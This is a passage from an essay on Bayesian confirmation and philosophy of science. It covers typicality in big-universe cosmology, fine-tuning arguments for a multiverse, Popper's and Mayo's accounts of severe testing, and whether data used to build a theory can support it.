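
In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) replies that a theory's likelihoods for all the possible data should add up to 1. In the crowded version of the model, the mostly blue theory gives "somebody sees red" and "somebody sees blue" each a probability of nearly 1, for a total of nearly 2.

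*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007) argues that Hartle and Srednicki's rule would end experimental science. Suppose a theory gives some reading a probability of 1 in 1,000, and our laboratory gets that reading. Normally this would count heavily against the theory. Under the rule it would not if a million laboratories on other planets run the same experiment, because somebody was bound to get that reading. We could repeat the experiment, since the chance that any of the million laboratories gets the reading three times in a row is only about 1 in 1,000. With a trillion laboratories, we would need five in a row. Because we don't know how many laboratories there are, we would never know when to stop repeating the experiment.

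Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, take the more moderate position that observation tests a theory together with an assumption about which of the observers we are. In the crowded version of the red and blue universe, seeing red favours the all-red theory by 50 to 1 if we assume that we are typical of all observers, but favours neither theory if we assume only that we are typical of observers who see red. They want to test such assumptions against one another, as we test theories. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) follows this approach and finds that when the theory and the assumption can both vary, assuming we are typical doesn't always give our data the highest likelihood.

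Anyone could use this competition to rescue any big-world theory by choosing the class of people we are assumed to belong to after seeing the result. On the mostly blue theory, for example, the assumption that we belong among the people who see red beats the assumption that we are typical of everyone by 50 to 1, simply because it makes our observation certain.

Hartle and Srednicki are right that we weren't selected at random, but Bostrom's rule doesn't require that we were, and without some such rule we couldn't learn from experiments in a big world. Their worry about which observers belong in the reference class is harder to answer, and Bostrom sets it aside in his paper. The choice of class matters little for laboratory results, because almost any class defined without mentioning the result leads to much the same conclusion. In the jovian case, the conclusion depends entirely on whether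 jovians belong in the class with us. There is no generally accepted answer to that question, so the odds of 1,000 to 1 deserve little trust.

Bostrom also assumes, for simplicity, that the number of observers is finite. If infinitely many observers see red and infinitely many see blue, the share who see red depends on the order in which we count them. The same observers give a share of one half if we alternate red and blue, and two thirds if we list two reds for every blue. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and it is one reason they disagree about testing inflation as a whole. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Arntzenius and Dorr (2017) extend the Bayesian framework to infinite populations, but Isaacs and colleagues still describe the problem as open.

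### This universe or some universe

Physicists have found that life could not have existed if certain constants of nature had been slightly different. Many people take this as evidence for a multiverse in which the constants vary from one universe to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* sets out the argument in terms of likelihoods. Suppose each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suiting life. The probability that some universe suits life is 0.001 if there is one universe and about 0.993 if there are 5,000, so the Bayes factor is about 993 to 1 in favour of the multiverse.

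White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, objects that this calculation leaves out part of what we know. We know that *this* universe suits life, and the chance of that was 1 in 1,000 however many others there are, so the Bayes factor for this more specific fact is 1. White gives the example of someone who feels sick and wonders whether Adam got drunk last night. If we knew only that somebody feels sick, this might be slight evidence that Adam drank too much, but it is no evidence once we know that the sick person is someone else. We have to use our total evidence, because a weaker statement that follows from it may support a hypothesis that the total evidence does not.

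Ian Hacking had made a similar charge in 1987. In his example, a gambler walks in, sees a double six and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times that night. This is a fallacy, since earlier rolls don't make a double six on this roll any more likely.

P. J. McGrath replied that the gambler could have walked in on any roll, while we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life. A better comparison is a gambler who waits outside until someone rolls a double six. Suppose there will be either one roll or up to 100. The probability that the gambler is called in is 1/36 with one roll and about 0.94 with up to 100, so being called in favours the longer game by about 34 to 1. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison fits. *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (Boyce, 2025) defends White's side against such analogies. *Indexicality, Bayesian background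 and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse* (Ruyant, 2024) holds that there are reasons to resist the multiverse argument, but that White's objection is not one of them.

Isaacs and colleagues try to argue without relying on analogies. They agree with White that we must use the specific evidence, but doubt that its probability is the same however many universes there are. Suppose someone stamps "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside of two universes, where the inhabitants can't see the labels. Universe One had a 1 in 1,000 chance of suiting life. But an inhabitant who talks about "my universe" doesn't know which one that is, so it doesn't follow that they should assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "my universe suits life".

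They therefore apply three leading rules for evidence about oneself to a toy example. There is either one universe or four. Each is a single room, equally likely to be black, white, red or green, and you find yourself in a black one. The table gives the Bayes factor for four universes against one, first if every room has an occupant and then if each room has a 1 in 10 chance of having an occupant.

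| Rule | What the rule looks at | Every room occupied | 1 in 10 chance of an occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | Whether anyone has your evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-indication | How many people have your evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | What share of people have your evidence | 1 | 3.4 |

On White's view, every cell in the last column would be 1. Isaacs and colleagues also prove that any rule meeting certain conditions favours n universes over one if n is less than 1 divided by the chance that a universe has observers. The conditions include that the universes are independent of one another and that our evidence depends only on what is inside our own universe.

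The result counts against White, but it gives the multiverse less support than its advocates might want. Under self-indication, fine-tuning makes no difference, because the rule favours more universes anyway. Under self-sampling, all the support comes from the fact that there is an observer at all, which is unlikely with a single universe. The colour of the room adds no support, even if an advocate says that the multiverse also explains the black room because some room was bound to be black.

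Each rule also has awkward consequences, as Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a device will destroy humanity in 2200, and that otherwise our descendants will fill the universe for a billion years. Self-sampling implies that the device will almost certainly go off, because otherwise we would be unusually early in human history.

### The cost of saying where we are

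*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) treats a theory of everything as a computer program that prints the whole history of the universe as a string of 0s and 1s, and measures the theory's complexity by the number of bits in the program. Other things being equal, the shorter program is better.

A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Its output contains every finite string of 0s and 1s, so it includes a perfect record of our universe, along with every false record. If we judged theories only by length, this program would be better than all of physics. Hutter calls it "rather a theory of nothing", because it predicts nothing until we know where in the output to look. To find the record of our universe, we would have to give its number, which in binary is the record itself.

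Hutter therefore adds the length of the instructions for locating the observer to the length of the theory. For the program that prints every number, those instructions are as long as the data the theory is meant to explain, so they cancel the saving. A program that runs every possible program does a little better. We can locate our universe in its output by specifying the program that generates it, but that program is an ordinary theory of physics, so the total is slightly longer than that theory alone.

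The number of bits needed to specify our location is closely related to the penalty for vagueness. In the clinic with 20 patients, if a theory implies that every sequence of results occurs somewhere, we need 20 more bits to specify which sequence is ours. The vague theory gave each sequence a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>. Hutter's version for probabilistic theories adds one bit of length for each halving of the probability, which also comes to 20 bits.

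Specifying our place in a big universe need not add much to the length of a theory. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the earth from the eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. He guesses that a straightforward program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, so even a small simplification of the laws would offset the extra bytes needed to locate us away from the centre.

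Hutter's reason for preferring the shortest total is a kind of self-sampling. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some maximum length. Unused bits at the end of a program don't change what it does, so a program that is one bit shorter has about twice as many padded versions within that limit, and we are about twice as likely to be in its universe. This avoids deciding who counts as an observer, but nobody has independent evidence that we occupy a random place among all possible programs. The lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language, which could matter when two theories have similar totals.

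### Which observation is ours

Bostrom, White and Hutter disagree about much, but on all three accounts, a theory on which every outcome happens somewhere gains support from an observation only through a further claim about which of the many observations is ours. This claim is an auxiliary assumption, and it can be wrong. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) notes that scientists using ordinary statistics also have to make such an assumption, namely that their repeated measurements are typical of what they are studying.

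Srednicki and Hartle describe a universe that begins with a Big Bang and expands forever, where random fluctuations occasionally produce a brain with exactly our memories and data. Given infinite time, these "Boltzmann brains" vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If we assume that we are typical of everyone with our data, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and what we see next will probably be disorder unrelated to our apparent past. If we assume instead that we live fairly soon after the Big Bang, we can predict that the world will go on much as before. Srednicki and Hartle argue that the success of such predictions supports the assumption that we are not typical.

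A sceptic could reply that some Boltzmann brains also remember successful predictions, so this test works only for people who trust their memories. Other claims about our place in the universe are easier to check. In a book published posthumously in 1698, the astronomer Christiaan Huygens reasoned that the earth was a typical planet, and concluded that the other planets probably had inhabitants much like us and some liquid that served as water.

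## Risky predictions and severe tests

Huygens claimed that other planets had inhabitants much like us, and this claim turned out to be false. Scientists tend to give more credit to a theory that could have failed in this way but didn't. The justification is less obvious, because a test can no longer count against the theory once the prediction has come true, so the earlier risk might seem irrelevant.

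The *predictive risk* of a theory is the chance that it will fail a test, judged before anyone knows the result. Popper made this risk central to his account of science, and philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether it matters once the result is known.

### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends light, so a star that appears close to the sun should seem to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but during a total eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare their positions with those in a photograph taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed because the absence of any shift would have refuted the theory.

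He concluded from this that a confirmation should count only if, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we would have expected something incompatible with the theory. The risk therefore depends on what people without the theory expect. A theory that predicts tomorrow's sunrise could fail, but it gains almost no support when the sun rises, because everyone expected that anyway.

In a footnote, Popper admits that the example is slightly too simple, because older physics could account for about half of Einstein's shift if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. The astronomers therefore had to distinguish between two sizes of shift, which is harder than detecting whether there was any shift.

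### Content and improbability

Popper connected risk with how much a theory tells us. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" tells us more than "It will rain on Friday", and it is also less probable, because it can go wrong in more ways. He therefore proposed measuring the content of a statement a by its improbability:

Ct(a) = 1 − P(a)

A tautology such as "It will rain on Friday or it won't" has a probability of 1 and a content of 0. It contains no information about the weather, and no observation can confirm it, because nothing can raise a probability of 1. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with a lot of content can't also want theories with a high probability.

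He also proposed a measure of how severely an observation e tests a theory h. If b is the background knowledge that we take for granted during the test, the severity is:

S = P(e|h and b) / P(e|b)

Suppose the theory entails e. The severity is about 1.1 if our background knowledge made e 90% probable, and 100 if it made e only 1% probable.

By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is also the factor by which e multiplies the probability of the theory, so a Bayesian could adopt Popper's measure unchanged. Popper nevertheless denied that surviving severe tests makes a theory probable. He thought that a universal law, which covers infinitely many cases, has a probability of zero, which no multiplication can raise. In his view, the theory instead gains *corroboration*, a report on how well it has stood up to tests so far, which scientists could use to decide which theory to work with next. Harold Jeffreys,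 however, gave precise laws a prior probability above zero, which evidence could then raise.

Popper wanted a theory's content to contribute to its corroboration. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, shows that the measure Popper eventually proposed doesn't achieve this:

C = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e) + P(e|h) − P(h) × P(e|h)]

Suppose two theories both entail a result that had a probability of 0.1. The first theory has a prior of 0.05 and gets a corroboration of 0.86. The second is much bolder, with a prior of 0.001, and gets slightly less, 0.82. Sprenger proves that no measure based only on the theory's prior, the result's probability, and the result's probability given the theory can reward both content and successful prediction while meeting a few other plausible conditions.

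This may not matter much, because content alone doesn't seem to deserve credit. One of Sprenger's examples adds "the chicken came before the egg" to the wave theory of light. The longer theory has more content and still entails the interference pattern that light makes after passing through two slits. But the experiment didn't test the claim about the chicken, and a theory should get credit only for content that the test put at risk.

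### Risk as expected evidence

Bayesians can also measure risk by asking how much evidence a test is likely to produce. The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds. If a theory H is true, the weight we should expect in its favour against a rival R is:

W = Σ P(E<sub>i</sub>|H) × log<sub>2</sub>[P(E<sub>i</sub>|H) / P(E<sub>i</sub>|R)]

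In the clinic with 20 patients, the precise theory gave each of its predictions a probability of 0.9, and the vague theory gave 0.5. If the precise theory is true, each patient should provide, on average, 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits of evidence for it. Over 20 patients this comes to 10.6 bits, or odds of about 1,570 to 1. If two theories both give each prediction a probability of 0.5, the expected weight of evidence is zero, and no number of tests will favor one over the other.

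The expected weight depends on the rival as well as on the theory:

| Probability the rival gives the predicted result | Expected weight if a theory giving it 0.9 is true |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.54 bits |

The same successful prediction supports a theory almost five times as strongly against a rival that predicted the opposite as against one that predicted nothing in particular. This quantifies Popper's rule about what we should have expected without the theory.

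The precise theory can also lose more support. If the vague theory is true, each patient should provide about 0.74 bits of evidence against the precise one. Jeffreys wrote that very accurate predictions are more likely to "be found wrong", but "they tell us much more if they are found right".

The blog Bayesian Spectacles illustrates this with dice. Someone rolls either an ordinary die or one with 60 sides, and reports a 5. The ordinary die gives this result a probability of 1/6 and the other gives it 1/60, so the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of the ordinary die. On the 60-sided die, 54 of the sides would have refuted the hypothesis that the die was ordinary, so that hypothesis had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving if it was false. Surviving multiplied its odds by 10, so in a case this simple the Bayes factor fully accounts for the risk.

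### Physics and psychology

Better measurements should make it harder for a false theory to pass a test. In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that they do in physics, but that in much of psychology they make it easier.

A physical theory usually predicts a number. Suppose some quantity could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a theory predicts 0.5. If the measurement has to come within 0.1 of this, a false theory has about a 20% chance of passing. If instruments ten times as accurate reduce the margin to 0.01, the chance falls to about 2%.

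A psychological theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Researchers test it by trying to reject the *null hypothesis* that the groups do not differ. But almost any two groups differ slightly, so with enough people the researchers will nearly always find a difference. A false theory then has about an even chance of predicting the right direction.

Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations in the predicted direction if a theory is true, and by 0.1 if it is false, with either direction equally likely. The theory succeeds if the difference is in the predicted direction and statistically significant at the 5% level. With 25 people in each group, a true theory succeeds about 81% of the time and a false one about 3%, so success has a Bayes factor of about 25. With 2,500 people in each group, a true theory succeeds almost 100% of the time and a false one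 about 47%, so the Bayes factor falls to about 2.

The larger experiment provides much more information, since it could easily distinguish a difference of 0.8 from one of 0.1. The researchers discard this information when they record only that the difference was significant. A theory that predicted the size of the difference would let them use it.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and …* (January 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman admits that he had read the paper many times without noticing this point, although Meehl put it in italics in the first paragraph. Gelman explains that physicists test the model they care about and learn something when it eventually breaks down. Many psychologists instead test a null hypothesis they never believed and treat its rejection as support for their own theory.

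Gelman doesn't think psychologists should imitate physics, because any model of human behaviour that precise would be a gross oversimplification. He thinks they should build the best models they can and replace them as the data reveal their flaws.

One commenter correctly objects that more data can make a directional prediction easier to refute, because researchers are more likely to detect a difference in the wrong direction. In the example above, a theory that failed the larger test would almost certainly be false. But passing would only about double the odds that the theory is true, however many people took part.

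### What the procedure would have done

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a Bayes factor can leave out something important about a test. According to Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), data warrant a hypothesis only if two conditions hold:

1. The hypothesis agrees with the data.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of an earlier book by Mayo, puts the second condition into a formula:

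Severity = P[d(T(not-H), H) > d(e, H)]

Here d(e, H) measures how badly H fits the actual data e, and T(not-H) is the data that the testing procedure T would produce if H were false. Severity is therefore the probability that T would have produced data that fit H worse than e does if H were false.

Unlike a Bayes factor, Mayo's severity also depends on the probabilities of data that the researchers might have obtained but didn't. It can therefore depend on what they would have done next if their first analysis had failed.

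Mayo illustrates the calculation with water leaving a cooling system. Its mean temperature is normally 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150, the average would have been lower than this about 98% of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed with a severity of about 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the mean is above 151, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153, because a true mean of 153 would usually have produced an average higher than 152.

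### Planning a test and judging its result

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Bayesians can value severe tests without adopting Mayo's definition. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made them.
2. Before the data are in, researchers can choose which hypotheses to compare and how much data to collect.
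3. Specific hypotheses with contrasting predictions are more likely to give strong evidence, and make it easier to limit the chance of misleading evidence.
4. Bayesians therefore have good reason to prefer severe tests when they plan an experiment.

Their worked example is an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, psychotherapy alone (A) and the same psychotherapy with MDMA (B). A vague hypothesis puts A's success rate below 50% and B's above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts A's between 20% and 30% and B's between 70% and 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a general model that allows any pair of success rates.

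Suppose 5 of 20 patients recover on treatment A and 15 of 20 recover on treatment B. The Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. With the same proportions but only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is 4.4, which is higher than the vague hypothesis gets from all 40 patients.

Data from more patients wouldn't add much support for the vague hypothesis, because it covers a quarter of the possible pairs of success rates and its Bayes factor can therefore never exceed 4. The limit for the specific hypothesis, which covers a hundredth of the pairs, is 100.

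To compare the tests in advance, van Dongen and colleagues average the absolute value of the log Bayes factor over all possible results. With 20 patients per treatment, they get 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one. Most possible results would count against the specific hypothesis, so researchers who choose it should be prepared to find they are wrong.

They also recommend calculating how often a planned test would mislead. In one example, with 36 people in each of two groups, a test of a real effect would produce evidence *against* it 9.6% of the time and no clear evidence either way 55% of the time. With 190 people per group, both figures fall to 1% or less.

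Mayo accepts the first premise as a description of Bayes factors but thinks it undermines the conclusion. Van Dongen and colleagues also offer a Bayesian version of Mayo's principle. In this version, we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the test was unlikely to produce misleading evidence for the claim. The second condition can't be necessary if the Bayes factor contains all the evidence.

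Mayo considers two ways out of this. One is to follow the statistician Richard Royall, who held that the probability of misleading evidence matters when we plan a study but not when we interpret its results. This position is consistent and close to what van Dongen and colleagues say elsewhere, but it means giving up their second condition. The other is to call a test severe if we can expect it to produce a large Bayes factor. Mayo objects that a hypothesis can easily get a large Bayes factor against a bad enough rival.

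Van Dongen and colleagues remark that a single white swan is enough to test "90% of swans are white" if the only alternative is "all swans are black". Mayo replies that one white swan hardly tests the 90% figure. If 30 swans out of 100 were white, "all swans are black" would still be refuted, and the Bayes factor for 90% would still be infinite. But that result would be more than 10<sup>44</sup> times as probable if 30% of swans were white as if 90% were.

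Van Dongen and colleagues made a similar point with the swans, arguing that a test's stringency depends on the rival hypotheses it includes, and that researchers should include the most plausible ones. Much of the work in testing Einstein's prediction was ruling out such rivals. According to Mayo, physicists had to refute a series of proposals that would have explained the shift while saving Newton's theory, and many of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did.

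Van Dongen and colleagues also imagine that the normal temperature in the water example is 100 degrees instead of 150. An average of 152 would then be alarming, yet the severity of the claim that the mean is above 153 would still be 0.16. Mayo answers that such an extraordinary reading would make engineers suspect their instruments, and that comparing 153 with 100 doesn't make 153 any better supported. By the same reasoning, an average of 152 would also be evidence for 154.

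Mayo seems right about the evidence. The data favour 153 over 100 by an enormous factor, but they favour 152 over 153 by about 1.6 to 1. Whether to sound the alarm is a separate question. With a flat prior, the probability that the mean is above 153 is also 16%, and a 16% chance of an ecological disaster is a good reason to act.

### Searching until something turns up

Mayo's most important example is a drug trial that finds no benefit. The company's analysts then divide the patients by characteristics such as sex, age and employment, and try other measures of benefit, until they find a group in which the treated patients did better. The Bayes factor for "the drug helps this group" against "the drug helps nobody" may be large. But the analysts would probably have found some such group even if the drug were useless, so the claim has not passed a severe test.

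Mayo objects to procedures that are likely to produce a false claim, not to every claim built from the data. Anyone who adds up a class's marks, for example, can safely state their average. In an earlier post on the Error Statistics blog, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, Mayo writes that even if the drug does help that group, the analysts are right for the wrong reason.

Suppose a useless drug is tested in 20 separate groups and has a 5% chance in each of producing a Bayes factor of at least 10. The chance of getting such a Bayes factor in at least one group is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

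A Bayesian can allow for this by looking at all 20 groups. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the drug helps nobody and a 50% chance that it helps exactly one group, with each group equally likely, so that each starts with a probability of 2.5%. Suppose also that the winning group has a Bayes factor of 10 and the others average 0.5. The Bayes factor for "the drug helps some group" is the average over all the groups, (10 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 0.975, so the data don't support the claim that the drug helps anyone. The probability that it helps the winning group rises to about 25%, but the probability that it helps nobody barely changes, from 50% to about 51%.

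Mayo rejects using low priors to deal with searches. On Mayo's view, the problem is that the test was bad at finding errors, however believable the claim may be. Changing a prior because of how someone ran an experiment would also break the Bayesians' own rules. But nobody has changed a prior here, since the 2.5% would have been just as appropriate if the analysts had looked at only one group.

This calculation needs the results for all 20 groups. If the company publishes only the best one, we learn only that its analysts searched and found something to publish. Suppose they would find something 64% of the time if the drug is useless and 90% of the time if it helps one group. The Bayes factor for their report is then 0.90/0.64, or about 1.4, instead of 10.

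So Bayesians can correct for a search, but the ordinary Bayes factor for the winning group doesn't include the correction. Mayo is right that van Dongen and colleagues say little about this. Their advice to choose specific hypotheses in advance would prevent the problem if researchers followed it, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the published result and doesn't know whether they did.

### Does risk matter after the result?

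Researchers can also get the result they want by collecting data until it appears. Someone who keeps running a standard significance test as the data come in will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect. Mayo argues that Bayes factors have the same weakness. They do if researchers compare the null hypothesis with whichever value best fits the data so far, because that value changes with the data. The Bayes factor against the null hypothesis will then eventually reach 20, or any other number.

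If the researchers fix both hypotheses in advance, including any prior over parameter values, the earlier limit on misleading evidence still applies. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence will ever favor the alternative by at least 20 to 1 is at most 5%, whatever stopping rule they use.

The two sides can still disagree even when nobody has hidden or selected anything. Suppose two researchers each toss a coin 12 times and get 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. One had planned to make 12 tosses, and the other to stop at the third tail. The Bayes factor between any two hypotheses about the coin's bias is the same for both researchers. But a fair coin would give at least 9 heads in 12 tosses 7.3% of the time, and at least 9 heads before the third tail only 3.3% of the time. By Mayo's standard, the claim that the coin favours heads has passed a slightly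 more severe test in the second case.

The Bayesian answer seems better here. It is hard to see why plans for tosses that never took place should affect what 12 actual tosses show about a coin. Mayo's question is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a laboratory's methods in general, since a method that often supports false claims is bad even if it was right this time.

Once the result is known, then, a prediction's risk seems to matter only through the likelihoods. But these must cover everything we have learned, including how the researchers chose what to test and report. A Bayes factor that leaves this out can be badly wrong, and most of Mayo's examples are of this kind.

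The two approaches agree about Adler. If he could have fitted his theory to anything the child did, he would have found an interpretation whether or not the theory was true. In that case the test has a severity of zero, and finding an interpretation has a Bayes factor of 1.

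## Whether data used to build a theory can support it

Adler's method produced something to fit every case, but so do many sound methods. A detective who follows the clues will always end up with a suspect who fits them, yet the clues are still useful evidence.

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, compares two ways of fitting a hypothesis to known facts. Within a day of the World Trade Center bombing in New York in February 1993, 19 callers claimed responsibility. They called after the first news reports, which greatly weakened their credibility. Less than a week later, investigators had found an identification number on a mangled piece of a van's chassis and traced it to the man who had rented the van. The investigators had also formed their hypothesis after the bombing to fit what they knew, yet the evidence for it was strong. Anyone who had heard the news could have made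 one of the calls, but a van that played no part in the bombing was much less likely to end up in that state.

Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* data if someone built it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been built to. On this definition, a theory can predict something people already knew. Astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for decades by 1915, but if Einstein didn't use the orbit to construct general relativity, his theory predicted it.

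Howson (1989), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, introduces the problem with an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Johann Balmer built a formula to fit the wavelengths of some of the lines in the light that hydrogen gives off. The formula also gave the wavelengths of other lines, which Balmer didn't know about. The problem is whether those lines would have supported the formula just as strongly if he had known about them when he built it.

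### Fresnel's bright spot

Giere argues in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses* that data built into a theory give it no support. He defends this with a case from 1818, when the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for work on diffraction, the way light spreads at the edges of objects. Augustin Fresnel entered a theory that treated light as waves. It gave the right pattern of light and dark bands for the shadow of a straight edge, but that pattern was already well known.

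Most of the judges believed that light consisted of particles. One of them, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Apparently none of the judges had seen such a spot or expected to. François Arago did the experiment, the spot appeared, and Fresnel won the prize.

Giere argues that the straight edge could not have tested the theory, because Fresnel refused to consider any theory that got it wrong. Whatever theory he submitted, true or false, was almost certain to get it right. In a later book, Giere wrote that facts used in this way have "no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken". The bright spot did not influence Fresnel's choice, so it had a good chance of exposing a false theory.

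On this view, the order of events doesn't matter in itself. Another scientist, Joseph-Nicolas Delisle, may have seen the spot a century earlier. Giere thinks that if one of the judges had remembered this and Fresnel had never heard of it, the old observation would have been as good a test as Arago's new one. If Fresnel had known about the spot, designed his theory to produce it and kept quiet, the judges would have mistakenly thought they were watching a good test.

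Howson objected that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. Once Fresnel had stated his theory, its content was fixed, and it implied one pattern for a straight edge. The experiment might have given a different pattern, which would have refuted the theory. But Fresnel, knowing the pattern, could not have put forward a theory that conflicted with it.

So we need to distinguish a theory that could have fitted anything from a theorist who would have found some theory to fit whatever was observed. Adler's theory seems able to fit anything the child did. Fresnel's theory ruled out almost every pattern of light and dark, even if Fresnel would have kept changing it until it matched the pattern he knew.

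Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out an absurd consequence of giving no weight to data that a theory was designed to fit. Suppose a hypothesis correctly predicts 100 results but gets the next one wrong, and a scientist modifies it to fit all 101. None of the results would support the new version, because the scientist designed it to fit them, but 100 of them would still support the old version, which got one wrong.

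It isn't even clear that the bright spot won Fresnel the prize. The philosopher John Worrall argues that the judges gave more weight to the straight edge. They noted in their report that Fresnel had made 125 measurements of its pattern, and that in 115 of them theory and observation differed by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre. Mayo thinks the judges reasoned that such close agreement would be very improbable if the theory were badly wrong about diffraction. That is a good argument however Fresnel arrived at the theory. He could make sure that it gave roughly the right bands, but that would hardly explain such close agreement in 115 measurements.

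### An urn and a class average

The urn of black and white tickets, from Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, is the standard counterexample to Giere.

Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, gets a black one 300 times, and concludes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. If every proportion was equally probable beforehand, this hypothesis had a probability of 6% before the draws and has about 96% after them, so the data that suggested it also strongly support it. The hypothesis could have failed, because 700 black draws would have reduced its probability to practically zero, even though the person drawing the tickets was in no danger of proposing a range that didn't fit, since they would have chosen a different one.

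The method is reliable because it rarely leads to a false conclusion. Whatever the proportion in the urn, the proportion in a sample of 1,000 will be within about three percentage points of it at least roughly 95% of the time.

Mayo has an even simpler example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The hypothesis is a class's average test score, calculated from the scores of everyone in the class. If the class has five students, who score 1,050, 1,120, 1,190, 1,240 and 1,300, the hypothesis is that their average is 1,180. This hypothesis comes directly from the data, and the data establish it beyond doubt.

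Mayo uses this to find the mistake in Giere's argument. Giere says that a hypothesis built to fit the data will fit them "no matter what", which can mean two things. One is that we'll get a fit *whatever the data are*, which is true of the class average. The other is that we'll get a fit *whether or not the hypothesis is true*. This is false of the class average, because the scores could not have led us to 1,180 if the average had been anything else. Giere's conclusion follows only if a fit is likely even when the hypothesis is false.

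Data used to build a theory sometimes fail to support it. Mayo imagines a psychic who claims he can see a drawing inside a sealed envelope, fails, and then says the power doesn't work when sceptical scientists are watching. The new claim fits the failure. But someone with no powers would have made the same excuse, so the failure is no evidence that the power works when the sceptics leave.

### Ninety-nine tosses of a coin

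If data can support a theory built to fit them, it is harder to explain why anyone should prefer predictions to such data. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives an example in which it seems impossible not to prefer predictions.

Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times, and the results look random. A person who has written them down is then asked for the first 100 results. They read out the 99 and guess that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people would put the probability of heads on that toss at about one half.

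Suppose another person predicts the results of 100 tosses before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 predictions are correct, and the prediction for the last toss is heads. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on that toss close to 1.

Both people have put forward the same theory, a list of 100 results, and the same 99 tosses agree with it, but those tosses give us different evidence about the two people. A predictor who was only guessing would have a 1 in 2<sup>99</sup> chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A predictor with a perfectly reliable method (a way of rigging the coin, perhaps) would be certain to get them right. Even if we first gave the predictor only one chance in a trillion of having such a method, the odds are now about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1 that they do. The person who read out known results would have got them right with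 or without a reliable method, so the Bayes factor is 1 and we have learned nothing about their ability to foresee the last toss.

Some philosophers had argued that Bayesians can't care about prediction, because the probability of a theory given the evidence depends only on the theory and the evidence. Maher replies that our evidence includes both the tosses and the fact that one person had seen them and the other hadn't.

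This advantage depends on our being unsure about the method. If we were certain that the predictor was guessing, we would attribute the 99 successes to coincidence, and the prediction for the last toss would still have a probability of one half of being right. If we were certain that both people had perfect methods, we would trust them equally. Maher also describes situations in which accommodation could be a better sign than prediction. Suppose the coin has already been tossed 100 times, and the experimenter shows people the first 99 results only if the last one was heads. Then anyone who is shown those results has evidence that the last toss was heads.

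In this example, the first 99 results don't make heads any more likely on the last toss of a fair coin. They support the last item on the list only by giving us a reason to trust the predictor who wrote it.

### When the tosses alternate

The philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example by making the 99 results alternate between heads and tails without exception. If both people continue the pattern for the last toss, we trust the person who has seen the results about as much as the person who predicted them.

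The arithmetic is almost the same as before. Suppose we initially thought there was one chance in a trillion that something would make the coin alternate. A fair coin would produce this particular sequence only once in 2<sup>99</sup> attempts, so even without a successful predictor, the results make it practically certain that something is making the coin alternate.

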